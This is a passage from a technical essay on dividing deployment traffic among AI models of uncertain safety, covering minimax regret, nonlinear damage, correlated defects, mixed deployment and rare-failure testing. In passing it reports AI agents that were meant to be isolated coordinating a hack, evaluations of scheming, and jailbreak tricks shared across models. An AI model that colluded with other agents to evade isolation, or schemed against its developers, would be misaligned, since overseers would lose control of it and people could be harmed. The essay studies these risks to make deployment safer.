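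Combining the regrets in a different way does not remove the dependence on the list of options. The same paper covers every rule that minimises a continuous function of an option's regrets and never prefers higher regrets to lower ones. Any such rule that satisfies independence with three or more options is equivalent to minimising expected harm under some set of probabilities. A developer that chose minimax regret because it had no credible probabilities therefore has to accept the dependence on the list.

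Defenders of the rule reply that C is relevant. Manski values a low largest regret because it keeps the result near the best achievable one, and C changes what is achievable. Without C, the only much safer model a developer could overlook is B, so sending B a third of its traffic gives some protection against that mistake. With C available, traffic on B gives no protection if the safer model is C, and it adds harm if B's harm rate is 12.

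This defence is convincing for a developer that has to answer for harm it could have avoided, for instance to a regulator who asks why it did not use the safest model on the market. It is less convincing from the users' side, since whether C was for sale makes no difference to a person harmed by A. Someone who cares only about the number of people harmed has reason to prefer a rule based on harm itself, and must then either assume the worst or find a credible prior.

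The dependence is at least limited to models that could be the safest on the list. The axioms in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) include the same restriction. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this restriction makes the rule immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because the seller has placed a clearly inferior version next to it. However, the restriction rules out few models that have little evidence behind them.

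### Padding the list of candidates

An untested model's interval runs from 0 to 10,000, so it could always be the safest. If the developer adds one such model to A and B, the cut-off rises only to 1. The untested model gets one conversation in 10,000, B gets none, and A gets the rest. If the developer adds two, A gets everything. Any developer has access to hundreds of untested models, and listing two of them would make minimax regret divide traffic the same way as minimax harm.

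The supplier of A, or a company team that prefers A, could exploit this by nominating candidates it doesn't expect anyone to use. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* warns of such gaming when a planner chooses between projects that firms propose. It proves that if an option is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can design an additional option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. The proof concerns choices of a single option, and the added option may need to have a negative cost in one scenario. Harm rates can't be negative, so manipulation is more limited here. Suppose either A's harm rate is 6 and B's is 1, or A's is 2 and B's is 12. If only one model can be used, no additional model could make minimax regret favor B over A, because A's regret can't exceed 6 and B's is at least 10 in the second case.

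A supplier can also gain traffic by listing its model twice. If two suppliers each offer a model with an interval of 1 to 12, each gets half the traffic. If one of them registers its model under a second name and the developer treats the names as independent, each of the three names gets a third of the traffic, so that supplier gets two-thirds. In the running example, however, listing B twice would leave its supplier with no traffic.

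One remedy in the same paper is to measure regret against the median option instead of the best one, so that adding a single extreme model has less effect. But the developer would then be comparing its choice with a middling model, and a supplier could still move the median by adding enough models.

A simpler precaution is to set the conditions for listing a model before anyone calculates the bounds. The developer could list only models that it is prepared to deploy and that have passed a minimum set of tests, and it could count models known to be identical as one. These conditions still affect the shares, so the developer should also recalculate the split with each unused candidate removed. In the running example, removing C moves a third of the traffic from A to B. The decision then depends on whether C was a serious alternative, and the developer should be able to defend its answer as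 carefully as it defends the bounds.

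## How does the answer change when harm does not grow in proportion to traffic?

The allocations so far assume that a model with twice the traffic causes twice the harm, and that the thousandth harm counts as much as the first. But a clinic's staff may catch ten wrong prescriptions a day and miss most of a hundred, while a secret that has already leaked can do little more damage by leaking again. When damage grows faster than traffic, even a developer that only minimises expected damage can have a reason to split its traffic, but splitting can make things worse when a small exposure does most of the damage.

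### Two models that may each have a hidden defect

Suppose each of two models independently has a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect, and a model without the defect causes no harm. Let *s* be the share of traffic that goes to defective models, and let the damage be *s*^η, on a scale where 1 is the damage from sending them all the traffic. When the exponent η (eta) is 1, damage is proportional to *s*. When η is 2, sending half the traffic to defective models causes a quarter of the full damage, and when η is 0.5, it causes 71 percent. As η approaches 0, even a small share causes nearly the full damage.

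With all traffic on one model, expected damage is 0.10 whatever η is. With an even split, there is a 1 percent chance that both models are defective and an 18 percent chance that exactly one is, so

expected damage = 0.01 + 0.18 × (1/2)^η

| η | Damage if half the traffic is on a defective model | Expected damage, one model | Expected damage, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
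| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of being defective, splitting traffic between them lowers the chance that all of it goes to a defective model from 10 to 1 percent, but raises the chance that some of it does from 10 to 19 percent. Damage is *convex* if it grows faster as exposure increases and *concave* if it grows more slowly. For two equally risky models, whatever their chance of a defect, an even split lowers expected damage whenever half the exposure causes less than half the damage.

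Adding models strengthens both effects. With ten independent models and equal shares, expected damage falls to 0.019 at η = 2 and rises to 0.65 as η approaches 0.

With convex damage, a riskier model can also get some traffic. If the second model has a 20 percent chance of a defect instead of 10, the best allocation at η = 2 still gives it 31 percent of the traffic, whereas it would get none if damage were proportional. The expected damage under this allocation is 0.075.

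### Which harms accelerate, and which do most of their damage early

Harm grows roughly in proportion to traffic when each user suffers separately, as with bad advice about a diet. It grows faster than traffic when something can absorb only a limited amount of harm, such as a team of reviewers who can correct only so many errors a day.

Harm can also grow faster than traffic when many copies of a model act together. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes how roughly 700 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, coordinated a hack to pursue goals none could have achieved alone.

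The number of similar models also matters in financial markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. In one experiment, every AI trader received commentary falsely claiming that the asset's displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average gap between the market price and the true value rose steeply with the AI traders' share of the market. When every trader was an AI, the gap was five to seven times as large as when none were. With neutral commentary, the AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. Each simulated market used a single AI model, so the experiment did not test whether mixing models would help.

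Harms that do most of their damage early include leaking a password, planting a security hole in widely used code, and corrupting the data used to train later models. But whether such a harm is concave depends on how often a defective model causes it. Suppose a defective model reveals a secret once in a million conversations, and the service handles ten million conversations a month. The model would leak the secret about ten times a month with all the traffic and five times with half, so the chance of at least one leak is above 99 percent in both cases. If each of two models independently has a 10 percent chance of being defective, splitting traffic between them almost doubles the risk of a leak, from 10 to 19 percent. If a defective model revealed the secret only once in a billion conversations, halving its traffic would halve the chance of a leak. Damage would then be proportional to traffic,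 and splitting would make almost no difference.

Damage can also have a threshold. Suppose a bank's fraud team can cope unless defective models serve at least 30 percent of customers. If two models split the customers evenly, one defect is enough to cause the damage, and the chance is 19 percent. If ten models have equal shares, it takes three defects, and the chance is 7 percent, lower than the 10 percent for a single model. If the threshold were 20 percent, two defects among the ten would be enough, and the chance would rise to 26 percent. With the 30 percent threshold, sending 80 percent of customers to one model and 20 percent to another carries the same 10 percent risk as using one model, because the smaller share can't cause the damage by itself.

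### A planner who fears the largest losses

Even when harm is proportional to traffic, a planner may consider a loss of everyone much more than twice as bad as a loss of half. In the x-pox example, exactly one of two treatments works and everyone who gets the other one dies. In the 2005 version, Manski adds that people agree on the probabilities: treatment *a* works with probability 0.3 and treatment *b* with probability 0.7. Let δ be the share of people who get *b*. If welfare is the survival rate, its expected value is

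0.7δ + 0.3(1 − δ)

This is largest at δ = 1, so the planner gives everyone *b* and accepts a 30 percent chance that humanity dies out. If welfare is instead the logarithm of the survival rate, the planner maximises

0.7 log δ + 0.3 log(1 − δ)

At the maximum, 0.7/δ equals 0.3/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.7. The planner gives *b* to 70 percent of people and *a* to 30 percent. The logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate *s* approaches zero, so this planner won't accept any risk of extinction. Manski also suggests functions that curve more sharply, such as −1/*s*², which would give a 57 to 43 split.

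Individuals can't divide the risk this way, because each person gets one treatment and either lives or dies. If people chose for themselves, they would all take *b*. Similarly, if thousands of companies each picked the AI model that looked safest, they could all pick the same one, even though society might be better off with some variety.

Manski also considers a planner who has a prior, a concave welfare function and an old treatment whose results are known. This planner gives a new treatment to at least some people if its expected result is better than the old one's, and to no one otherwise. Even when the expected result is better, the planner may keep some people on the old treatment. The fear of large losses is then a reason to limit a promising new model's share, but not to try an unpromising one. In the earlier example, the model with a 20 percent chance of a defect got traffic only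 because the better model might be defective too.

Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, found that a planner should split people between treatments across a range of trial results only if the welfare function curves strongly enough. They see strong risk aversion in public attitudes to medicine, such as the old instruction to doctors to "first, do no harm".

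In the running example, taking the logarithm of welfare barely changes the allocation. In the earlier choice between B and an old model known to cause 5 harms per 10,000 conversations, B received 36.36 percent of traffic. B still receives 36.36 percent if the developer measures welfare as the share of harmless conversations, and 36.35 percent if the developer takes the logarithm of that share. The difference is small because at least 99.88 percent of conversations are harmless under every allocation, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. A developer worried about large amounts of harm should therefore apply the curve to the number of harms, for instance by squaring it.

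### Minimax regret when damage is curved

Manski (2005) proved that minimax regret splits traffic between two undominated models. The proof holds for any shape of the welfare function, provided the largest regrets change continuously with the traffic shares. *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (Manski 2009) extends the result to a large class of problems with nonlinear welfare functions and with treatments that affect one another.

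The shape of the welfare function still affects the shares. Suppose half of patients survive with an old treatment, and either 10 or 90 percent would survive with a new one. Minimax regret assigns half of the patients to the new treatment if welfare is the survival rate, but only 36 percent if welfare is the logarithm of that rate.

We can apply the same idea to model A, which causes between 2 and 6 harms per 10,000, and model B, which causes between 1 and 12.

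| Damage as a function of total harm *H* | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| √*H* | 61% | 39% |
| *H* | 67% | 33% |
| *H*² | 74% | 26% |

Squaring total harm reduces B's share because only B could push the total above 6. (Squaring regret is a different change, which matters when the bounds come from limited tests.) When damage is not proportional to total harm, the developer also needs to know how high the two harm rates are, as well as the difference between them. An increase from 6 to 12 harms adds 108 to the squared total, while an increase from 2 to 8, which is also 6 harms, adds only 60.

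Minimizing maximum regret and minimizing expected damage can lead to opposite choices when damage is concave. For the two models that each have a 10 percent chance of a defect, with η = 0.5, regret is largest when exactly one model is defective. It can reach 1 if all traffic goes to one model, but only 0.71 with an even split, so the even split minimizes maximum regret. However, it raises expected damage from 0.10 to 0.137. A developer with good evidence for the 10 percent figure should choose the allocation with the lower expected damage.

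Manski's continuity condition fails when any use of a model causes a fixed amount of harm. Suppose B's supplier gets access to customer records as soon as B serves its first user, and this adds *F* harms per 10,000 conversations on the whole service. If the developer sends a positive share *y* to B, its largest regret is 5(1 − *y*) if A is the worse choice and 10*y* + *F* if B is. The two are equal at *y* = (5 − *F*)/15. At *F* = 1, B gets 27 percent of the traffic, and the largest regret is 3.67, compared with 4 if everything goes to A. Once *F* exceeds 1.25, sending everything to A has the lower largest regret, so B's share drops from 25 percent to zero. Manski (2008) makes an exception for such cases in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, where minimax regret always leads to a split unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to splitting as such.

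### The argument for mixed deployment

Some AI safety researchers recommend *mixed deployment*, which means running several different models side by side when any of them might have a serious hidden flaw. Copies of one model share its flaws, so if a developer uses a single model, either every copy is flawed or none is. Using only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no copy is flawed, but adding other models gives a better chance that at least some copies are sound. Which of these matters more depends on how damage grows as the share of flawed copies rises.

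Supporters of mixed deployment expect harm to grow faster than the share of traffic sent to flawed models, because a sound minority can limit what those models do. A sound model might report another model's suspicious behaviour, point out a security hole in its code, or expose a contradiction in its answers. The main counterargument is that a single flawed model may be enough to leak a secret or corrupt the training data of later models. Supporters accept that mixing would be harmful if such cases dominated, but they hope other safeguards can contain them.

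When traffic is split so that each request goes to one model, a sound model never sees a flawed model's replies and can't object to them. To get that protection, the developer would have to make the models check one another's work, which costs more. Splitting traffic evenly between two equally risky models also helps only if halving a flawed model's traffic cuts the damage by more than half. If the model needs only one unnoticed opportunity to steal data, halving its traffic may barely reduce its chance of success.

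Models may also share flaws because their developers trained them in similar ways. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a shared training method produces flawed models. Each model then departs from the shared result, in either direction, with probability ε. With many models and equal shares of traffic, the flawed share is about 1 − ε if the method is bad and ε if it is good. Expected damage is therefore

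*p*(1 − ε)^η + (1 − *p*)ε^η

When *p* = 0.1 and η = 2, expected damage is 0.10 if all the models are alike (ε = 0). It falls to 0.09 at ε = 0.1, returns to 0.10 at ε = 0.2 and reaches 0.13 at ε = 0.3. With proportional damage, any variety increases expected damage.

Variety has a drawback here because it also makes each model riskier. At ε = 0.1, a model's chance of being flawed is 18 percent instead of 10. In the two-model example, variety added no such risk, and each model's chance stayed at 10 percent. A developer that wants variety should therefore check whether getting it means using riskier models. Adding a second model trained as carefully as the first is very different from adding a poorly tested one for the sake of variety.

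### When the defects are linked

If either both models are defective or neither is, expected damage is 0.10 for every η, however traffic is split between them. More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the two models' defects, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are fully shared. The chance that both models are defective is then 0.01 + 0.09ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula for two models that make the same mistake. The table shows expected damage with an even split.

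| Correlation | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the effect of splitting, which is a benefit when damage is convex and a drawback when it is concave. Adding more models can't fully make up for the correlation. If every pair of models has a correlation of 0.5 and η is 2, splitting traffic equally among an unlimited number of models gives an expected damage of 0.055, the same as splitting it equally between two independent models.

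With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of a defect, and each pair has a correlation of zero. The chance that all three are defective could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the defects were fully independent. This uncertainty matters most when serious damage requires every model to fail.

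### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly studied shared failures using test questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. It also analyzes 20 models' ratings of how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. For the multiple-choice questions, it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

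| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, but sharing a company had no clear effect on agreement in the résumé ratings. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, and for architecture and size where they had those details. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between them. A developer that treated these two models as independent might therefore gain almost nothing by using both.

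*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models are wrong at the same time, which agreement on wrong answers doesn't show. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2 percent of a set of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent is just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. In a group of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. The average correlations were 0.46 and 0.53 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.38 and 0.40 on a harder set.

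Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model treated a claim as true, based on its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family. If defects had the same correlations as these errors, pairing models from different families would lower the split's expected damage at η = 2 from 0.071 to 0.067.

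Two studies from September 2026 cast more doubt on choosing models by provider. In one, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios before running their market simulation, and compared the part of each model's behaviour that mispricing didn't explain. Among the 21 pairs of models, the more capable pairs behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. However, the paper lists only eight models, two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

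Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that the number of providers poorly predicts whether models will fail together. They instead measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts when it processed them together, adjusting for length and the characters used. Good compression suggests that the answers share structure. Across 38 models from 20 providers, pairs that were more different on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning.

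Tieman and Markou also tested groups of five models that answered by majority vote. The groups with the most variety on their measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. A developer that splits traffic wouldn't get this benefit, because only one model answers each request.

### What shared wrong answers say about serious harm

Benchmark studies measure whether two models fail on the same question, whereas the damage formula depends on whether both models have a serious defect. Suppose A and B each answer 5 percent of requests wrongly, and the developer assigns requests at random. About 5 percent of answers will be wrong, whether or not the models fail on the same requests. The overlap matters when one kind of request suddenly becomes common, for example because a trick for getting around safety rules spreads online. With an even split,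 all the traffic is at risk if the trick works on both models, and half is at risk if it works on only one.

Shared wrong answers are therefore indirect evidence. They suggest that models learned from similar data or through similar methods, which could also give them the same hidden defects. But part of the similarity may come from the test format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined which questions 24 models got wrong together. The largest pattern beyond general ability came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Benchmark errors are also common, while the harms in the running example occur a few times in 10,000 conversations, so a correlation measured on benchmark errors may not hold for those harms.

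Some studies suggest that harmful behaviour varies more between models than wrong answers do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests had different safety scores, and that the correlation between capability and safety within organisations averaged near zero. The finding that capable models make similar mistakes therefore may not apply to harm. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested AI agents in dilemmas involving either loyalty or a threat to the agent's survival. Some model families showed opposite tendencies across the two, which would make their failures less likely to coincide.

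Other evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that every model family was weak at resisting inputs designed to make it misbehave. A second supplier may therefore provide little protection against harms caused by deliberate attacks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that the theoretical reasons for serious misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, are not specific to one company's training methods. If so, a severe case at one company is a reason to worry about other companies' models.

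The developer can give every candidate the same attacks and audits and count how many serious flaws they share, but that count is weak evidence about flaws nobody has found. Without a credible estimate of the correlation, it can still use bounds. If each model has a 10 percent chance of a defect, the chance that both are defective lies between 0 and 10 percent. Expected damage from an even split is then between 0.05 and 0.10 at η = 2, and between 0.10 and 0.141 at η = 0.5. For two equally risky models, the developer can decide whether to split without knowing the correlation, as long as it knows whether damage grows faster or slower than traffic, but it needs the correlation to judge whether the benefit is worth the cost of running a second model.

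## What if the bounds are themselves estimated from limited tests?

The calculations so far treat each model's bounds as known, as they would be after unlimited testing. A developer with only a few thousand tests must also allow for sampling error, because chance may have made one model look better than it is.

Let *Y* be A's measured advantage, which is how many more harms per 10,000 B produced than A in the tests. Repeating the tests would give different values of *Y*, spread around a true test difference μ with standard error σ. A's advantage in deployment lies within *K* of μ, where *K* comes from evidence about how far tests and deployment can differ. The known bounds in the running example correspond to μ = 2.5 and *K* = 7.5.

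The developer now needs a rule that gives A's share of traffic for every possible test result, rather than a single allocation. Wald's approach judges such rules by their average results over repeated tests. Montiel Olea and colleagues apply it to a policymaker who must decide on a new policy using trials from other countries. They assume that *Y* follows a normal distribution and that the policymaker knows σ. The same mathematics applies to the developer, with test suites in place of countries and models in place of policies.

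### Dominance and minimax harm give no guidance

A rule is *admissible* unless some other rule's average harm is never higher and sometimes lower. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible if, for some range of true test differences, either model could be the safer one in deployment. Even a rule that sends all traffic to whichever model did worse in the tests is then admissible.

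To see why, suppose that a second rule dominated the first, and take μ = 2.5. A could be safer in deployment, so the second rule can't give A a smaller average share than the first. B could also be safer, so the second rule can't give A a larger average share either. The two average shares must therefore be equal, and the same argument works for every μ between −7.5 and 7.5. With normally distributed errors, two rules with the same average share for every μ in such a range must agree on practically every test result, so the second rule can't dominate the first.

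When *K* is zero, dominance eliminates many more rules. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that, with a single normal estimate, it then leaves only cut-off rules, which send all traffic to A if *Y* exceeds some number and none otherwise. The new result also depends on the type of error. If *Y* could never miss μ by more than 1 and *K* were 1, a value of *Y* above 2 would prove that A was safer. A rule that ignored the tests and always split traffic evenly would then be dominated.

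Minimax harm has the opposite problem, since it can lead to the same rule whatever the tests show. It kept all traffic on the old model, which has a known rate of 5 harms per 10,000, and even excellent test results for the new model don't change this. A worse model can do well in tests by chance, so any rule that sometimes moves traffic to the new model causes more than 5 harms per 10,000 on average if that model is actually worse.

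Montiel Olea and colleagues give a more general condition for this. The old model's harm rate doesn't have to be known, as long as it can reach its highest value in a case where the new model is no better. Moving traffic to the new model can't reduce harm in that case, so no rule has a lower maximum harm than staying with the old model. If both models could cause harm in every conversation, all rules have the same maximum harm, and minimax harm gives no basis for choosing among them.

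A developer could avoid this by first using the tests to rule out some harm rates and then applying minimax harm to the rest. The developer would have to choose how much confidence to require before ruling out a rate, and that could affect which model it chooses.

### When to follow the tests and when to split

Minimax regret does use the tests. If *K* is at most 1.25σ, it sends all traffic to the model that tested better. If *K* is larger, one minimax-regret rule is

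share of A = (*Y* + ρ)/(2ρ)

with 0 and 1 as the limits. The number ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = *K*(2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. (The January 2026 manuscript appears to print this bracket with its sign reversed in one place, which would leave no positive solution. Its appendix has the version given here.)

The threshold comes from the case where the models do equally well in tests, so μ = 0. The tests then carry no information, and either model could be safer in deployment by *K*. A rule that gives A half the traffic on average has an expected regret of *K*/2 whichever model is safer, and a rule with any other average has a higher expected regret in one of the two cases. Every rule's largest expected regret is therefore at least *K*/2.

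Now suppose the tests slightly favour the wrong model, so that B is better in tests by a small amount ε but A is safer in deployment by *K* − ε. Compared with the case where μ = 0, the smaller deployment gap lowers the expected regret of following the tests by about ε/2. But the chance of choosing B rises by about 0.4ε/σ, which adds about 0.4*K*ε/σ to the expected regret. The increase outweighs the reduction when *K* exceeds √(π/2)σ, or about 1.25σ. The largest expected regret from following the tests is then above *K*/2. A gradual rule avoids this because it reacts less to small misleading differences.

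The next table applies the rule to the running example, with *K* = 7.5 and a measured advantage for A of 2.5. The numbers of tests are based on assumed test harm rates of 4 per 10,000 for A and 6.5 per 10,000 for B.

| σ | Tests per model | Share of A | Largest expected regret, minimax-regret rule | Largest expected regret, always following the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105,000 | 67% | 3.75 | 5.61 |
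| 3 | 11,700 | 67% | 3.75 | 4.15 |
| 5 | 4,200 | 73% | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| 6 | 2,900 | 100% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

With many tests, A's share is two-thirds, as it was with known bounds. The largest regret is 3.75 instead of 3.33 because it now covers every possible test difference, including zero.

The developer should split traffic when it has many tests and concentrate it on one model when it has few. With few tests, which of two nearly equal models looks better is a matter of chance, so following the tests already works like tossing a coin between them. With many tests, the same small difference in test results shows up almost every time, and if it favors the wrong model, the developer will almost always choose wrongly.

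Beyond about 2,900 tests per model, further tests do not lower the largest expected regret. They still lower regret when one model is clearly better in tests, but only evidence that reduces *K* can lower the maximum. The table also shows that splitting traffic has little benefit at first. With 4,200 tests per model, a developer that always sends all traffic to the model with better test results has a largest expected regret less than 1 percent above the minimum.

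A developer may have several test suites, some more like deployment than others. If the closest suite's *K* exceeds 1.25 times its standard error, a rule that uses only that suite already achieves minimax regret. Below that threshold, the optimal rule combines the suites and gives more weight to those that are precise and close to deployment.

Stoye found the threshold for a single estimate in 2012. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended the result to many estimates and used it to assess a programme in Burkina Faso that had built schools in 132 of 293 nominated villages. Yata applied the rule to the choice of whether to build schools in the top 20 percent of the remaining villages. Evidence from villages near the programme's cut-off score only bounds the effect in villages further away. Across a plausible range of limits on how quickly outcomes change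 with the score, the decision under the rule was not to expand the programme, because doing so would not be cost-effective.

### Choosing among infinitely many rules

When *K* exceeds 1.25σ, other rules have the same largest expected regret. Stoye and Yata's rule gives A a share of

Φ(*Y*/√(2*K*²/π − σ²))

When μ = 0, both rules give A half the traffic on average and have an expected regret of *K*/2, which is the maximum for each rule. The same is true of any weighted average of the two, so there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. These rules can split traffic differently given the same data. For example, if σ is 1 and *K* is 2, ρ is about 1.88. At a measured advantage of 1.88, the first rule gives A all the traffic, while Stoye and Yata's gives it about 93 percent.

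Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the first rule because it splits traffic least often. A policymaker may find a split inconvenient or think it unfair to treat similar people differently. The first rule splits traffic only when *Y* is between −ρ and ρ. Since ρ is smaller than *K*, it never splits traffic when the same model is better at both estimated bounds, *Y* − *K* and *Y* + *K*. Stoye and Yata's rule always gives both models some traffic.

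The recommendation rests on a proof covering all rules that treat the two models alike, depend only on *Y*, never lower A's share when *Y* rises, and change that share fastest near zero. No minimax-regret rule of this kind splits traffic over a narrower range. A narrower range would make A's share change too steeply near zero, so the rule's expected regret, like that of always following the tests, would exceed *K*/2 when the tests slightly favoured the wrong model.

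The first rule also does better away from the worst case. Suppose σ = 1, *K* = 2, and A's true advantage in tests is 4, so that A is safer in deployment by 2 to 6. The largest expected regret is then about 0.01 for the first rule and 0.04 for Stoye and Yata's. Comparing rules separately at each true test difference can also eliminate some bad ones. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that always splitting evenly does worse in this comparison, though it is admissible in the usual sense.

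A developer that considers only the largest expected regret has no reason to prefer either rule. A developer that wants to avoid splits could let an irrelevant detail of the test data, such as the last digit of *Y*, decide which model gets all the traffic. This can closely approximate a minimax-regret split, but it would be hard to defend to users or a regulator.

The developer can also use the first rule to ask how large *K* could be before it would have to split. If *Y* is positive, the answer is 1.25σ or, when larger,

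*Y*/(2Φ(*Y*/σ) − 1)

The second number is always the larger of the two. With a measured advantage of 2.5 and σ = 5, it is about 6.5. If the developer could show that tests and deployment differ by at most 6.5 harms per 10,000 instead of 7.5, it could send all traffic to A, even though the estimated bounds would still run from −4 to 9.

Simply putting the estimated bounds into the formula for known bounds also works well when *K* is large. At *K* = 2σ, the largest expected regret is less than 0.1 percent above the minimum.

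### Squaring regret

Expected regret treats a guaranteed moderate loss and a gamble with the same average loss as equally bad. Suppose the models do equally well in tests, but A causes 7.5 fewer harms per 10,000 in deployment. An even split has a regret of 3.75. Following the tests is equally likely to give a regret of 0 or 7.5, which also averages 3.75. If we square regret before averaging, the even split scores about 14 and following the tests scores about 28.

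*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* showed in 2022 that minimising the largest expected squared regret always splits traffic when *K* is zero. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, extended this to any *K*. Their rule is

share of A = 1/(1 + e^(−2*aY*/σ))

*a* is 1.23 when *K* is zero and falls towards zero as *K* grows, so wider bounds move the split closer to even. It is the value that maximizes expected squared regret when the true difference is *a*σ in the test and *a*σ + *K* in deployment. A's share equals the probability, given the test result, that A is safer, for someone who initially considered this case and the same case with the models swapped equally likely.

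The table compares the three rules for σ = 1 and *K* = 2, where *a* is about 0.47.

| Measured advantage of A | Rule that splits least often | Stoye and Yata's rule | Squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 66% | 62% |
| 1 | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| 1.88 | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

At a measured advantage of 5, the squared-regret rule still sends almost 1 percent of traffic to B, even though the estimated bounds run from 3 to 7 in A's favour. A developer that makes many such choices with separate tests can expect good and bad luck to average out, so it has reason to use ordinary expected regret instead. Squaring makes more sense for a single large decision, where one unlucky test result could send all traffic to the wrong model.

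These formulas require normal errors and bounds that extend equally far on both sides of the estimate. Kitagawa and colleagues, like Yata, find their rule by first letting the unknown quantities vary only along a straight line. They then look for the line that is hardest for the decision maker and confirm that its solution works for the full problem. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that minimax problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

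With two models and a limited number of tests, the calculation is usually manageable. The developer can list the possible pairs of failure counts and a fine grid of possible harm rates, then solve for the share of traffic that model A should get after each pair of counts. Expected regret is linear in those shares, so this is a linear programme. This method also avoids the normal approximation, which works poorly when failures are rare.

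### What zero failures show

With 3,000 tests per model and the harm rates assumed above, the developer would expect about one failure from A and two from B, but could easily see none from either. The measured difference and its estimated standard error would then both be zero, as though the developer knew that the two models were equally safe in tests.

If a model fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

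*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the same formula, its misgrading rate could be as high as about 11 per 10,000, close to B's upper limit in the running example.

Suppose A passes 9,000 tests and B passes 3,000, both without a failure. The 95 percent upper limits on their harm rates are about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, or 3.3 and 10 per 10,000. If the developer treats these as known bounds, with zero as the lower limit for both, the formula for known bounds gives A 10/13.3 of the traffic, or 75 percent. A different confidence level would give the same split, because the 3 cancels and A's share of the traffic equals its share of all the tests. A supplier could therefore gain traffic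 by running more tests, even easy ones, so the developer has a reason to choose the tests itself. The calculation also doesn't account for any difference between the tests and deployment.

### Measuring failures too rare to count

Some recent methods estimate low failure rates without millions of tests. They make failures more common in a controlled way and then calculate how common they would have been otherwise.

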